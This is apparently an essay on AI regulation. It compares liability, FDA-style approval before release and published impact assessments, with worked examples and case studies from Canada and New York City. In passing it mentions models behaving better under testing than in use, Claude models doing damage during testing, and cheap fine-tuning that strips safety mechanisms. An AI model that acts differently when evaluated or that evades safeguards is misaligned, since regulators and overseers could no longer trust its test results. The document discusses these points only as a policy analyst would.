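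The other two considerations favour regulation. A dam collapse or a hotel fire can do more damage than the owner could pay for. Owners can lose only what they own, which gives them too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. A frontier developer whose model helped to cause a catastrophe could be in the same position. Victims may also fail to sue, either because they can't trace the harm to its source or because each of them has lost too little. Suppose a precaution costing one hundredth of the harm would prevent it, but a lawsuit costs more than a victim has lost. Nobody sues, so the firm has no reason to take the precaution. Class actions help by sharing the cost of one suit among many people, but somebody still has to notice the pattern of harm first.

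### The model and a worked example

Shavell's model puts most of this into two formulas. Let x be the amount a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident when it spends that much, and h the harm that an accident would do. Care makes accidents less likely, but each further dollar helps less than the one before. Society bears the cost of both care and accidents, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

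x + p(x)h.

A firm that faces only liability does a different sum. Let q be the probability that the victims sue after an accident, and y the value of the firm's assets. The firm minimises

x + p(x) q min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets, since a firm cannot pay out more than it has. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the firm counts only part of the harm and spends too little on care. A regulator can simply order firms to take care, but it does not know how much harm each one would do. It therefore sets a single standard for everybody, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

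In this example, a firm that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x) = 1/(1 + x), so spending 9 leaves a one-in-ten chance. An accident would do harm h of 64 at half of the firms and 136 at the other half, and all firms have ample assets. The cost to society, x + h/(1 + x), is lowest when (1 + x)² = h, so the best level of care is 7 for the less dangerous firms and about 10.66 for the others. A regulator who knows only that the average harm is 100 sets the standard at 9. Under liability, a firm responds to qh instead of h, so it chooses the x at which (1 + x)² = qh.

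| Arrangement | Care by a firm with harm 64 | Care by a firm with harm 136 | Average cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | 7 | 10.66 | 18.66 |
| Uniform standard of 9 | 9 | 9 | 19.00 |
| Liability, q = 0.25 | 3 | 4.83 | 23.58 |
| Liability, q = 0.9 | 6.59 | 10.06 | 18.69 |
| Minimum standard of 7 plus liability, q = 0.9 | 7 | 10.06 | 18.68 |

When victims sue nine times out of ten, liability costs about 18.7 and beats the uniform standard, because each firm adjusts its care to the danger it knows it poses. When they sue one time in four, the cost of liability rises to about 23.6 and the uniform standard is much better. The two are equal when q, the chance of a lawsuit, is about 0.69. Only that chance differs between these cases, not the technology. The case for free release therefore depends heavily on how often people notice and pursue the harms that AI systems cause.

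A firm with too few assets to pay for the harm it does takes less care, just as a firm that is rarely sued does. A firm that would do harm of 136 but owns only 34 spends 4.83 on care even if its victims are certain to sue, exactly as much as a rich firm whose victims sue one time in four. Courts can make up for rare lawsuits by raising damages to h/q, the harm divided by the probability of a lawsuit. With q at 0.25, they would award four times the harm, and the firm would again face the full expected cost. But the court would have to know q, and the more dangerous firm would need assets of 544 to pay. Raising damages does not make a firm more careful if it already could not pay the smaller award.

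### Using both together

Liability and regulation can also be used together. Shavell finds that using both is generally best when firms face less than the full cost of their accidents, provided the threat of a lawsuit is not too weak. The regulatory standard makes the less dangerous firms take a minimum of care, and liability leads the more dangerous ones to take more. Because liability also gives firms a reason to take care, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would alone.

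In Shavell's numerical example, an accident does between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best standard used alone requires every firm to spend $86.12 on care. If firms have assets of $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, liability alone does better than that standard, and combining liability with a $70 standard does better still. If assets are $60,000 and victims sue half the time, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any firm spend more than $86.12, so adding liability to the standard has no benefit.

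The worked example shows the same pattern. Combining liability with the minimum standard is best when q is above roughly 0.62, and below that the standard of 9 alone is best. Liability alone is best only when victims always sue and firms can always pay, but Shavell's calculation leaves out the cost of running the regulator. When q is 0.9, adding the minimum standard saves society only about 0.01 per firm, so liability alone would be better if enforcing the standard cost more than that. The model therefore supports free release where nearly all victims sue, firms can pay, and advance checks cost more than they would save.

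Liability also depends on firms understanding their own risks. In an extension of the model, Shavell supposes that the regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not. If firms underestimate the danger, they take even less care under liability than in the basic model, which strengthens the case for a standard. If they overestimate it, liability alone may be enough.

### When nobody knows what a court will demand

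The argument so far has assumed strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever its victims sue. Courts more often apply negligence, under which the firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) shows that negligence can lead a firm to choose the wrong level of care even if every victim sues and every firm can pay, because the firm has to choose before a court decides how much care was required.

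Extra care then both reduces the expected harm that the firm may have to pay for and improves its chance of paying nothing. Take p(x) = 1/(1 + x) again and a harm of 100, for which the socially ideal level of care is 9. If a court is equally likely to require 7 or 11, the firm does best to spend 11 and escape liability. If the court is equally likely to require 2 or 16, meeting the higher requirement costs too much, so the firm spends about 6.1 and accepts an even chance of losing in court after an accident. The average requirement is 9 in both cases, but the firm takes too much care when uncertainty is moderate and too little when it is great.

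Kolstad and colleagues expect great uncertainty with new technologies, and their example in 1987 was genetic engineering. AI developers are probably in a similar position, since courts have had little time to settle what counts as reasonable care in building a model. Under such uncertainty, a minimum standard set in advance moves firms closer to the ideal level of care. The minimum should be lower than the ideal, because firms know that a court may ask for more and will go beyond it. Where firms are already too careful, a minimum standard makes matters worse. The model also suggests using regulation alone where a successful lawsuit is practically impossible, for instance because many people each suffer a loss too small to notice. A slightly higher interest rate for graduates of certain colleges could be such a loss.

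Shavell describes another weakness of negligence. A firm that takes the required care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to limit how much of the risky activity it does. A lender that had tested its model properly would owe nothing for the remaining errors, whether it used the model on a thousand applicants or a million. Strict liability would make the lender pay for those errors, though it would probably also bring more lawsuits.

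Liability can even hold back the innovation that Thierer wants to protect. *Litigation and Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) presents a model in which firms benefit society by more than they earn, and courts sometimes blame a safe firm after an accident. Fear of this keeps some safe firms out of the market. A regulator who examines a product beforehand and finds it safe can shield its maker from later claims, which can do more good than harm even though regulators also make mistakes. A complete shield makes sense only if the product is worth having even when its maker takes too few precautions. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that vaccines might meet this condition and that aircraft would not. An AI developer who fears unpredictable juries more than a regulator might accept a wait for approval in return for such a shield.

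## The case for official approval before release

An approval regime reverses Thierer's default of free release. A company may not sell or use an AI system until an authority has accepted the company's evidence about it. The usual model is the FDA's review of medicines.

### Testing joined to a veto

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as the power to make a firm test its product, combined with the power to decide from the results whether the firm may go ahead. For example, a drug company tests a new molecule on animals, then on healthy people to check for toxicity, and then on patients to check that it is safe and works. It sends the results to the regulator, whose experts can refuse to let it market the drug. Even after approval, the regulator can demand more trials, change the warnings on the label or take the drug off the market.

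The power to require information and the power to block a release are each weaker without the other. California's law on frontier models requires reports but gives nobody a veto. A licence that any firm can get by paying a fee and filling in a form keeps some sellers out, but nobody learns anything about the product.

The veto also gives firms a reason to behave well over many years. A drug company earns more from its newest products than from its older ones, so it always expects to need the regulator's consent again soon. Frontier developers would be in much the same position because they release new models often.

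### Proposals from 2017 to 2023

In an early proposal, *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, argued that a federal agency should have to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone sold or distributed them. The maker would have to show that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that measures against harmful misuse were satisfactory. The agency could attach conditions to its approval. For example, it could approve a cruise-control program only for highways, and anyone who used it elsewhere could face penalties.

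Tutt also sketched the minimum evidence that might be required. The maker of a self-driving car would have to show, with 95% confidence, that the car had fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure based on American driving in 2012. The maker of a program that screens job applicants would have to show, with the same confidence, that its favoured candidates did not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%.

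Tutt suggested sorting algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain, so that most software would not need review. The lowest category, the "white box", only follows instructions set in advance. Earnest's first scorecard was a white box, so it probably would not have been reviewed, despite the harm that Massachusetts alleges. A list of sensitive uses would probably be a better filter, because a system's opacity is a poor guide to whom it can hurt.

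In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) start from the EU's list of high-risk categories, which include credit decisions. They would treat each system in these categories as unlawful until its provider had justified it to a licensing authority. The provider would have to show that the system is secure, does not discriminate, is accurate, is appropriate for its purpose and allows errors to be corrected. The details come mostly from European data protection law. Accuracy covers both the input data and the results. The provider would also have to show that it uses no more personal data than it needs and that people can effectively contest a decision.

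A licence could allow one use of a technique and forbid another. Researchers have found that tiny tremors in computer mouse movements can be a sign of Parkinson's disease. Malgieri and Pasquale would let a healthcare provider draw that inference to offer early help, but not a company that wanted to turn such people away. Licences could require audits and renewals, and fees would help fund the authority. The public could read at least a summary of each justification.

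Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies, and suggest that a provider might have to demonstrate fairness, accuracy and validity once its system affects more than a million people. But that check would come only after the system had been used on a million people, and a lender like Earnest might never reach that number. They concede that a small firm's system can also be very risky, and would prefer to give small firms lighter duties than to exempt them fully.

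In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) consider licences only for the most dangerous frontier models. A developer would have to meet safety standards to get and keep a licence for wide deployment. They also consider a licence for development, because someone could steal a model before its release and companies use new models internally first. The developer might have to protect the model against theft and assess the risks before training it. American law already requires something similar for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before they fly, and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

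Anderljung and colleagues did not want licensing immediately. They thought that it could burden developers more than the risks of 2023 models justified, and that governments first needed agreed standards, reliable tests and expert staff. Models have since come much closer to the level of danger they had in mind, as Mythos shows, but the standards have advanced less, at least in public.

### The calls of 2026

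In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, called for FDA-style approval of AI, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. According to a Chinese account of the interview, IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), Hinton said that a drug company does about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI needs at least a requirement like this.

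On 4 December, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposed federal law. It would require independent safety testing of AI systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. Testing would have to come before anyone used or deployed the system, so the law could cover a model that a company runs only internally.

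*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another American proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, as they already do for nuclear sites and pathogen laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies to check the safeguards.

Some rival proposals would give the government less power. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a confidential draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds are close to those in California's law. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the danger would also have to be imminent, and that critics complain technology firms would be dictating an acceptable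 body count. This power helps only if the government learns of the danger in time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that the industry and the administration might agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision.

### Why supporters want proof before release

The strongest argument for approval is that some harms are irreversible or too large for any company to pay for. Compensation cannot bring back people killed in an attack that a model made possible. Malgieri and Pasquale add that withdrawing a product late can also do harm. After Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, some users who depended on it suffered emotional distress. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but that a check before launch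 would have spared it from choosing between the harm of leaving the chatbot available and the harm of withdrawing it.

Requiring approval also gives companies a reason to find out what their products do. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. A rich technology company can budget for fines, but it can't earn money from a product it isn't allowed to sell. Company employees' comments to Reuel and colleagues about their evaluations also support this argument.

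To see how the incentive works, suppose a developer expects to earn $100 million from a model and thinks there is a 5% chance it is dangerous. A dangerous model would do $5 billion of damage, of which the developer could pay only $200 million. A safety test costs $10 million, and the developer drops any model that fails it. The table gives the average outcome in millions of dollars. The figures for society include the developer's earnings and all the damage.

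| Choice | Developer | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | 90 | −150 |
| Release after a test that catches every dangerous model | 85 | 85 |
| Release after a test that catches half of them | 82.5 | −37.5 |
| No release | 0 | 0 |

Without a rule requiring approval, the developer skips the test because it costs more than it saves the company. If the developer must pass the test to sell the model, it runs the test, since gaining 85 is better than gaining nothing, and society gains 85 instead of losing 150. But this benefit depends on how many dangerous models the test catches. If it misses half of them, society would be better off with no release. With these numbers, releasing the models that pass is worthwhile only if the test catches at least about 65% of the dangerous ones.

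### Where AI fits the drug model badly

Carpenter and Ezell ask which conditions make approval workable for medicines, and find that frontier AI meets several of them poorly. They neither endorse approval for AI nor rule it out.

Every patient who takes an approved drug takes the same molecule, but an AI model can change after approval. Customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. It is then unclear whether the altered model needs a new approval, or whether reports about one version apply to another. Supporters of approval before release can point to financial regulators, which already supervise products that change. British and Spanish investment funds need authorisation before they start, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) suggests that an AI agent under similar rules could need a new review after any material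 retraining or large increase in ability.

This reply works for a lending scorecard, since the lender knows when it changes a variable, but it is much weaker for a general model that outsiders can alter. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development* reports that training on a few examples can remove a model's safety mechanisms for as little as $200. A developer can watch for this if it keeps the model on its own servers, but not if it publishes the model for anyone to download.

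Uncertainty about the harms themselves is a deeper problem. Drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and trials can estimate how often they occur. With AI, people can name some harms but can't say how likely they are, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. There are other harms that nobody has imagined yet. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, mostly finds the kinds of problems that testers think of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

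Carpenter suggests in an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that regulators may need to treat imagining disasters as at least as important as estimating their probability. Supporters can add, following Kapczynski, that knowledge about drugs was also poor before companies had to produce it. This answers only part of the objection. Approval can establish whether a model can do something people already fear, such as breaking into a network, and it would probably lead to better tests, but it can't show that a general model is safe in every use. A regulator also couldn't refuse every model for which someone can imagine a catastrophe, because it would then approve none.

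An AI model can also cause harm before it goes on sale. Someone can steal and copy a model that fails its tests, whereas a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused. A model can also do damage during testing, as Anthropic's Claude models did. To address these risks, Anderljung and colleagues suggest licensing the development of models. CFG, a European think tank, goes further and wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, even Lorica (2026), who is sceptical of new rules, finds it more practical to make laboratories evaluate internal models before using them to develop their successors, but asks who would set the criteria.

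Earlier control helps with theft and with accidents during testing, but before training there is no model to test. The authority would have to judge the developer's security and procedures instead, losing much of the evidence that makes approval valuable. It would also still have no control over developers abroad. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe, which used to have looser drug rules, moved towards the American standard instead of undercutting it. The precedent is only mildly reassuring, since people anywhere can download a model from a country with lax rules.

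Finally, the FDA depends on many other institutions. Doctors control prescriptions, insurers keep lists of the drugs they cover, and research hospitals know about trials. Bank regulators see hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter, and American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI has few comparable institutions, and a business that deploys a model often lacks the expertise and access to test it properly. Supporters can reply that few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and that data-centre operators could report the enormous computing power that training takes. Examiners inside those companies would see even more. This reply is convincing for frontier developers as long as training stays expensive, but it doesn't cover the many businesses that deploy their models.

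An industry of a few large firms is easier to oversee, but requiring approval may also help keep it concentrated. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* makes Lyons's point about start-ups and adds that holding back one general-purpose model could slow progress across the economy. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns of "check-box certification" and of regulators who come to serve the industry. Anderljung and colleagues propose subsidies for smaller developers, independent experts and a waiting period before officials can join the companies they regulated. These measures would reduce the cost of applying and the risk of regulatory capture, but they would not reduce the harm caused by delay.

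### Building approval in stages

Carpenter and Ezell think that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, but that governments could help to create them. Drug approval grew in stages. A 1906 American law let officials inspect and remove drugs already on sale, but review before sale came only in 1938. Lighter AI rules, such as registration and incident reporting, could help regulators learn how to define a model and which tests predict problems. Drug regulators have also learned to accept early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting for survival data. An AI regulator would need comparable early signs of catastrophic risk, and Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of them one of the two greatest obstacles to approval, along with the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions.

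Carpenter's draft adds that governments may be able to reverse AI rules more easily than rules in other fields, so they could try parts of an approval regime without committing to creating a whole agency. Such trials are most informative when outsiders can study the results, which they cannot do with Washington's unpublished testing framework. Carpenter and Ezell also acknowledge that, with a step-by-step approach, the worst harms could occur before regulators have learned enough, leaving a situation that is hard to escape.

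## The case for a published impact assessment before use

An approval regime needs an authority that can judge the evidence, and for most AI systems no such authority exists yet. Supporters of impact assessment ask for something easier to set up. An organisation would have to publish a study of a system's likely effects before using it, but would not need anyone's approval. It could still use a system that its own study describes as risky, but the public would know about the risks.

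If Earnest had published an impact assessment in 2015, it would have had to list the college default rate among its inputs and say which borrowers this might harm. Before Earnest made its first loan, a civil-rights group could have raised the objection that Massachusetts raised years later.

### The model in environmental law

The idea comes from the National Environmental Policy Act, which the US Congress passed in 1969. Before a federal agency builds or licenses a major project such as a dam, it must write a detailed statement of the likely effects on the environment, the harm that cannot be avoided and the alternatives. The agency normally publishes a draft, invites comments and answers them in the final version. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act forbids "uninformed" decisions rather than "unwise" ones, so an agency that has completed these steps may go ahead despite the harm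 it predicted.

The duty to write a statement would probably have achieved little if courts had not soon let citizens sue over inadequate ones. A judge could stop the work until the agency had written a better statement, so agencies hired biologists and other specialists to write statements that would survive in court. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor studied the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, and concluded that these specialists had more influence when outside critics could pressure the agency. The process also became slow. Statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, according to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies about what a statement must cover.

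Reisman, Schultz and colleagues applied the idea to software in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), a report for the AI Now Institute. Their proposal was for public agencies, which were buying programs to help decide, for example, who gets benefits. An agency would publish a list of the systems it uses or plans to buy and assess each one for unfairness and other harms. It would disclose the assessment and take public comments before buying the system. Independent researchers would get access to study the system's effects over time, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use that the agency had failed to correct.

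The right to challenge an assessment corresponds to lawsuits under environmental law. Neither Canada's rules nor New York City's, the two best-studied attempts to put the idea into practice, expressly let people sue over an inadequate assessment. Outsiders also have a harder time checking a statement about a model than one about a dam, because they can send a biologist to the river but usually can't run the model.

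### Selbst's institutional argument

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that any law requiring these assessments will leave developers a lot of discretion, because only they know enough to do them. He expects companies to use that discretion to avoid liability and protect profits, since lawyers won't want damaging facts in writing and managers won't want to delay a product. He therefore thinks that, in the near term, assessments will rarely lead companies to find and repair harms early.

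Selbst still supports the duty, because even an imperfect assessment leaves a record of what the developer tested and why it chose one design over another. Lawmakers know little about such choices now, and they can learn from the records even if many companies comply half-heartedly. He thinks the duty could also help change the industry's culture over time. If engineers come to see assessment as part of doing the job properly, they will need less policing. He recommends that regulators learn how developers work and ask for documents at the points where a team already pauses to review a project. If Selbst is right, the duty should produce useful records in its first years, before it leads to better systems.

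### Canada's questionnaire

Canada has the most developed example. Since 2019 its federal government has required departments to assess software that makes or supports administrative decisions, such as visa decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, updated in May 2026, is an online questionnaire with a score for each answer.

| Part | Examples of what it covers | Questions | Maximum points |
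|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, disadvantaged clients | 10 | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who built it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether the department can explain its results, whether it learns during use | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | Rights, health, income, whether the effects are reversible | 20 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, sources, security | 16 | 55 |
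| **All risk questions** | | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | Whom the department consulted and when | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | Data quality, audit trails, appeals, privacy | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | | **41** | **77** |

A department first completes the questionnaire when it begins to design the system. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score. If the mitigation answers earn at least 80% of their maximum (62 of 77 points), the department deducts 15% from the raw score. It then divides the result by 169 to get a percentage. Level I (little or no impact) goes up to 25%, Level II (moderate) up to 50%, Level III (high) up to 75%, and Level IV (very high) up to 100%.

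The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. Shortly before the system goes into production, the department completes the questionnaire again to check that the answers match the system it has built, and publishes this second version. It must review the assessment on a regular schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

Suppose a system gets 96 of 169 risk points, or 56.8%, which puts it in Level III. It stays there if its mitigation answers earn 61 points, but with 62 its score falls to 81.6 points, or 48.3%, and it drops to Level II. The system may then make the final decision by itself, whereas Level III requires a person to make it.

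A department can therefore earn permission to take people out of the decision by promising good records, appeals and data checks. This is reasonable if those measures reduce the harm as much as a human decision-maker would, but the scoring doesn't measure whether they do. The deduction is the same whichever measures earn the points, even if they have little to do with the system's main risk. A team that knows the threshold is 62 points can look for the easiest ones to earn. It could score nothing for consultation and still qualify, since the other mitigation questions are worth 67 points.

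Under the instructions, a team that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but not for risk questions, where ignorance counts as low risk. If the team in the example could not answer questions that should have added 12 of its 96 points, it would score 84, or 49.7%, which would put the system in Level II without any mitigation.

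A department that buys a program from a vendor and can't find out how the vendor trained it could easily be in this position. The second round of answers helps, since the team should know more by then, but anything it still doesn't know lowers the score. Instructing teams to choose the highest score instead would give them a reason to find out. Some harmless projects would look risky at first, but their teams could bring the score down by answering the questions.

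### Canada's assessments in practice

It is unclear how many departments follow the rules. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) studied all 409 entries in the federal AI register, which the government first published in November 2025. The entries came from 42 of more than 200 federal bodies. The researchers saw few completed impact assessments, and they cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a public assessment.

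The other 96% did not necessarily break the rules. About 86% of the registered systems are for government employees, often for tasks such as searching or summarising documents, and 44% were still in development. Many of them probably don't need an assessment. The register doesn't show how many systems the duty covers, so it can't be used to calculate a compliance rate.

The register also leaves out information about systems that matter to the public. Canada's border agency uses Fuzzy Search to flag travellers and goods as high-risk. The program draws on 28 banks of personal information, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers use the flags. Chinook, which officers use to process visa applications quickly, doesn't appear under that name. The immigration department maintains that Chinook is an Excel-based tool and not AI.

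The immigration department uses a separate program to sort temporary visa applications by complexity. The program can approve an applicant's eligibility in simple cases, but an officer makes the final decision and only officers can refuse applications. The questionnaire in its published assessment put the program in Level II. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared this assessment and a peer review by Canada's National Research Council with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada.

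The official documents show that the program is a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple tests. When the reviewers suggested trying more complex models, the department kept the tree because it was easier to explain. But only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long answer, and the department has not published much of the supporting material, such as records of its bias tests.

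The department rated the program's effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact". Applicants on Reddit wondered whether their nationality counted against them and how much money in the bank was enough. Some wrote about waits of over a year and visits or job offers that depended on the timing. The assessment covered gender bias but hardly dealt with nationality, personal finances or the effects of long waits.

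Only about 5% of the posts concerned this type of visa, and Reddit posters are not representative of applicants. They also could not know whether the program had affected their cases, and a shortage of officers could cause the same delays. The comparison is good evidence that the assessment leaves applicants' questions unanswered, but weak evidence that the program harmed them.

### What happens to the people who fill in the form

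An assessment might still be worthwhile if it made developers notice problems. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes an exercise in which 38 students on an AI ethics course, working in small teams, assessed an invented product, a realistic video-chat agent. Half the teams assessed it as a general-purpose product and half as a tool for interviewing job applicants. Each team completed one of three templates, from Canada, a US government council or Microsoft. Students answered the same questions before and after the exercise, which took place within an 80-minute class.

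Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. Some students raised issues that nobody had mentioned beforehand, such as job losses and the need for audit trails. But Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. They also had no comparison group that discussed the product without a template, so an hour's conversation might have had the same effect.

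People seem to notice the harms that a form mentions, so an assessment may miss a harm that the form leaves out. Five students who used Microsoft's template listed stereotyping as a new concern, and nobody who used the other two did. Several students who used the US government's template began to worry about children, and only that template had a question about them. Canada's template also suited the general-purpose product badly, because it requires the team to say what decision the system will be used for.

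Professional developers know more than students but have less time. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024) is based on an analysis of 107 internal assessments at a large audio-streaming company and interviews with eight people involved. A trained representative helped each product team answer more than two dozen questions about its system. The problems the teams found included a program that made compilations only for artists with a minimum number of tracks, and recommendations that could be worse in new markets, where the company had little data about listeners.

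Ashar and colleagues credit the process with improvements to search and recommendations, less use of personal data and additional safety mechanisms. Teams also ran into obstacles that a questionnaire could not remove. They did not know how to measure fairness or how large a gap should lead them to act. Some had inherited old systems that nobody fully understood, or depended on data from another team with different priorities. Many lacked the time and engineers for the tests they had been told to run.

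This is the best evidence that an assessment can change a product, but the researchers carried out the assessments themselves and did not measure whether users or artists were better off. The company had also chosen to do this work, and the assessments were internal. The study therefore supports Selbst's view that willing teams make assessments useful, but it can't show how a legal duty would affect an unwilling company or whether publication would help.

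### New York City's published audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The employer must also notify applicants. The audit is much narrower than an impact assessment because it covers only race and sex.

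Its main figure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish a low ratio and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The missing documents do not prove that anyone broke the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer judges whether its own use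 meets this test, and two employers using the same software can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but employers may have posted mainly the favourable results. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad ratio, because it could help someone suing them for discrimination, whereas the city's fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation.

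Results were worse in a larger collection. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a few low ones can be spread over many audits.

Most of the ratios are also uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could fall if all the unknown applicants belonged to a single group, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

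Some audits could not have detected bias. A few used invented applicants, including some whose scores came from a random-number generator. Employers may also post an audit based on pooled data from several companies, which may include little or no data from their own hiring. The city kept no central archive, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address.

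Enforcement relied on complaints, although applicants could rarely tell whether a covered tool had scored them. The State Comptroller later examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City officials had found one problem among 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

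New York City has promised to improve its enforcement of Local Law 144, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (DCI conducts the bias audits the law requires). The agency responsible now has a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Results so far have been poor because the law let employers decide whether it applied to them and was hardly enforced, so a publication requirement without those weaknesses could do better.

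### Box-ticking or something to contest

Critics fear that organisations will learn to produce a satisfactory document instead of a better system. A student in Johnson and Heidari's study noticed this risk in Canada's template, where many of the mitigation questions cover whether a department has a procedure for dealing with a problem, but not what the procedure contains. A department could therefore earn the points as easily with a weak procedure as with a good one.

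Supporters reply that even a weak document is useful once it is public, because outsiders can contest it. Research on these schemes partly supports this. Das and colleagues could compare the visa program's official rating with applicants' accounts because the department had published the rating. Gerchick and colleagues discovered the random scores because employers had posted the audits.

But finding a fault doesn't correct it. In environmental law, a critic could take a bad impact statement to court and stop the project. New York's law gives job applicants no right to sue, and researchers who find a worthless audit can only write about it. Critics also can't tell that an assessment is missing when each organisation decides for itself whether the duty applies. A public list of all systems in use, as Reisman and colleagues proposed, would help more with this than a longer questionnaire.

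Publication also gives organisations a reason not to look for problems, or not to record the ones they find. The streaming company's teams may have been frank partly because they were writing for colleagues. Lawmakers can protect frankness by letting organisations send the full assessment to a regulator, as California's privacy rules and Article 27 of the EU's AI Act broadly do, but the public then has less to contest. They could also bar courts from using a published assessment against the organisation that wrote it. This would encourage disclosure but could take evidence away from people the system had harmed. A reasonable compromise might be to publish the system's purpose, inputs and test results, and give the regulator the internal discussion.

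### Evidence that would settle the question

None of these studies compared harm to people from systems with and without an assessment. Canada could easily provide some evidence, because departments complete the questionnaire twice. If the government published both versions, researchers could count how often a team changed the system's data, safeguards or purpose between them. An unusual number of projects with just over 62 mitigation points, or with final scores just under 50%, would suggest that teams were aiming at the thresholds.

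An experiment would be more convincing. A company with hundreds of models could choose at random which teams assess their models before launch, and have someone outside the teams measure errors and gaps between groups afterward. If the assessed systems did no better than the others, the criticism that assessments are box-ticking would be largely right, at least for that company. To test whether publication adds anything, the company could publish a random half of the assessments and compare those systems with the ones whose assessments stayed private.

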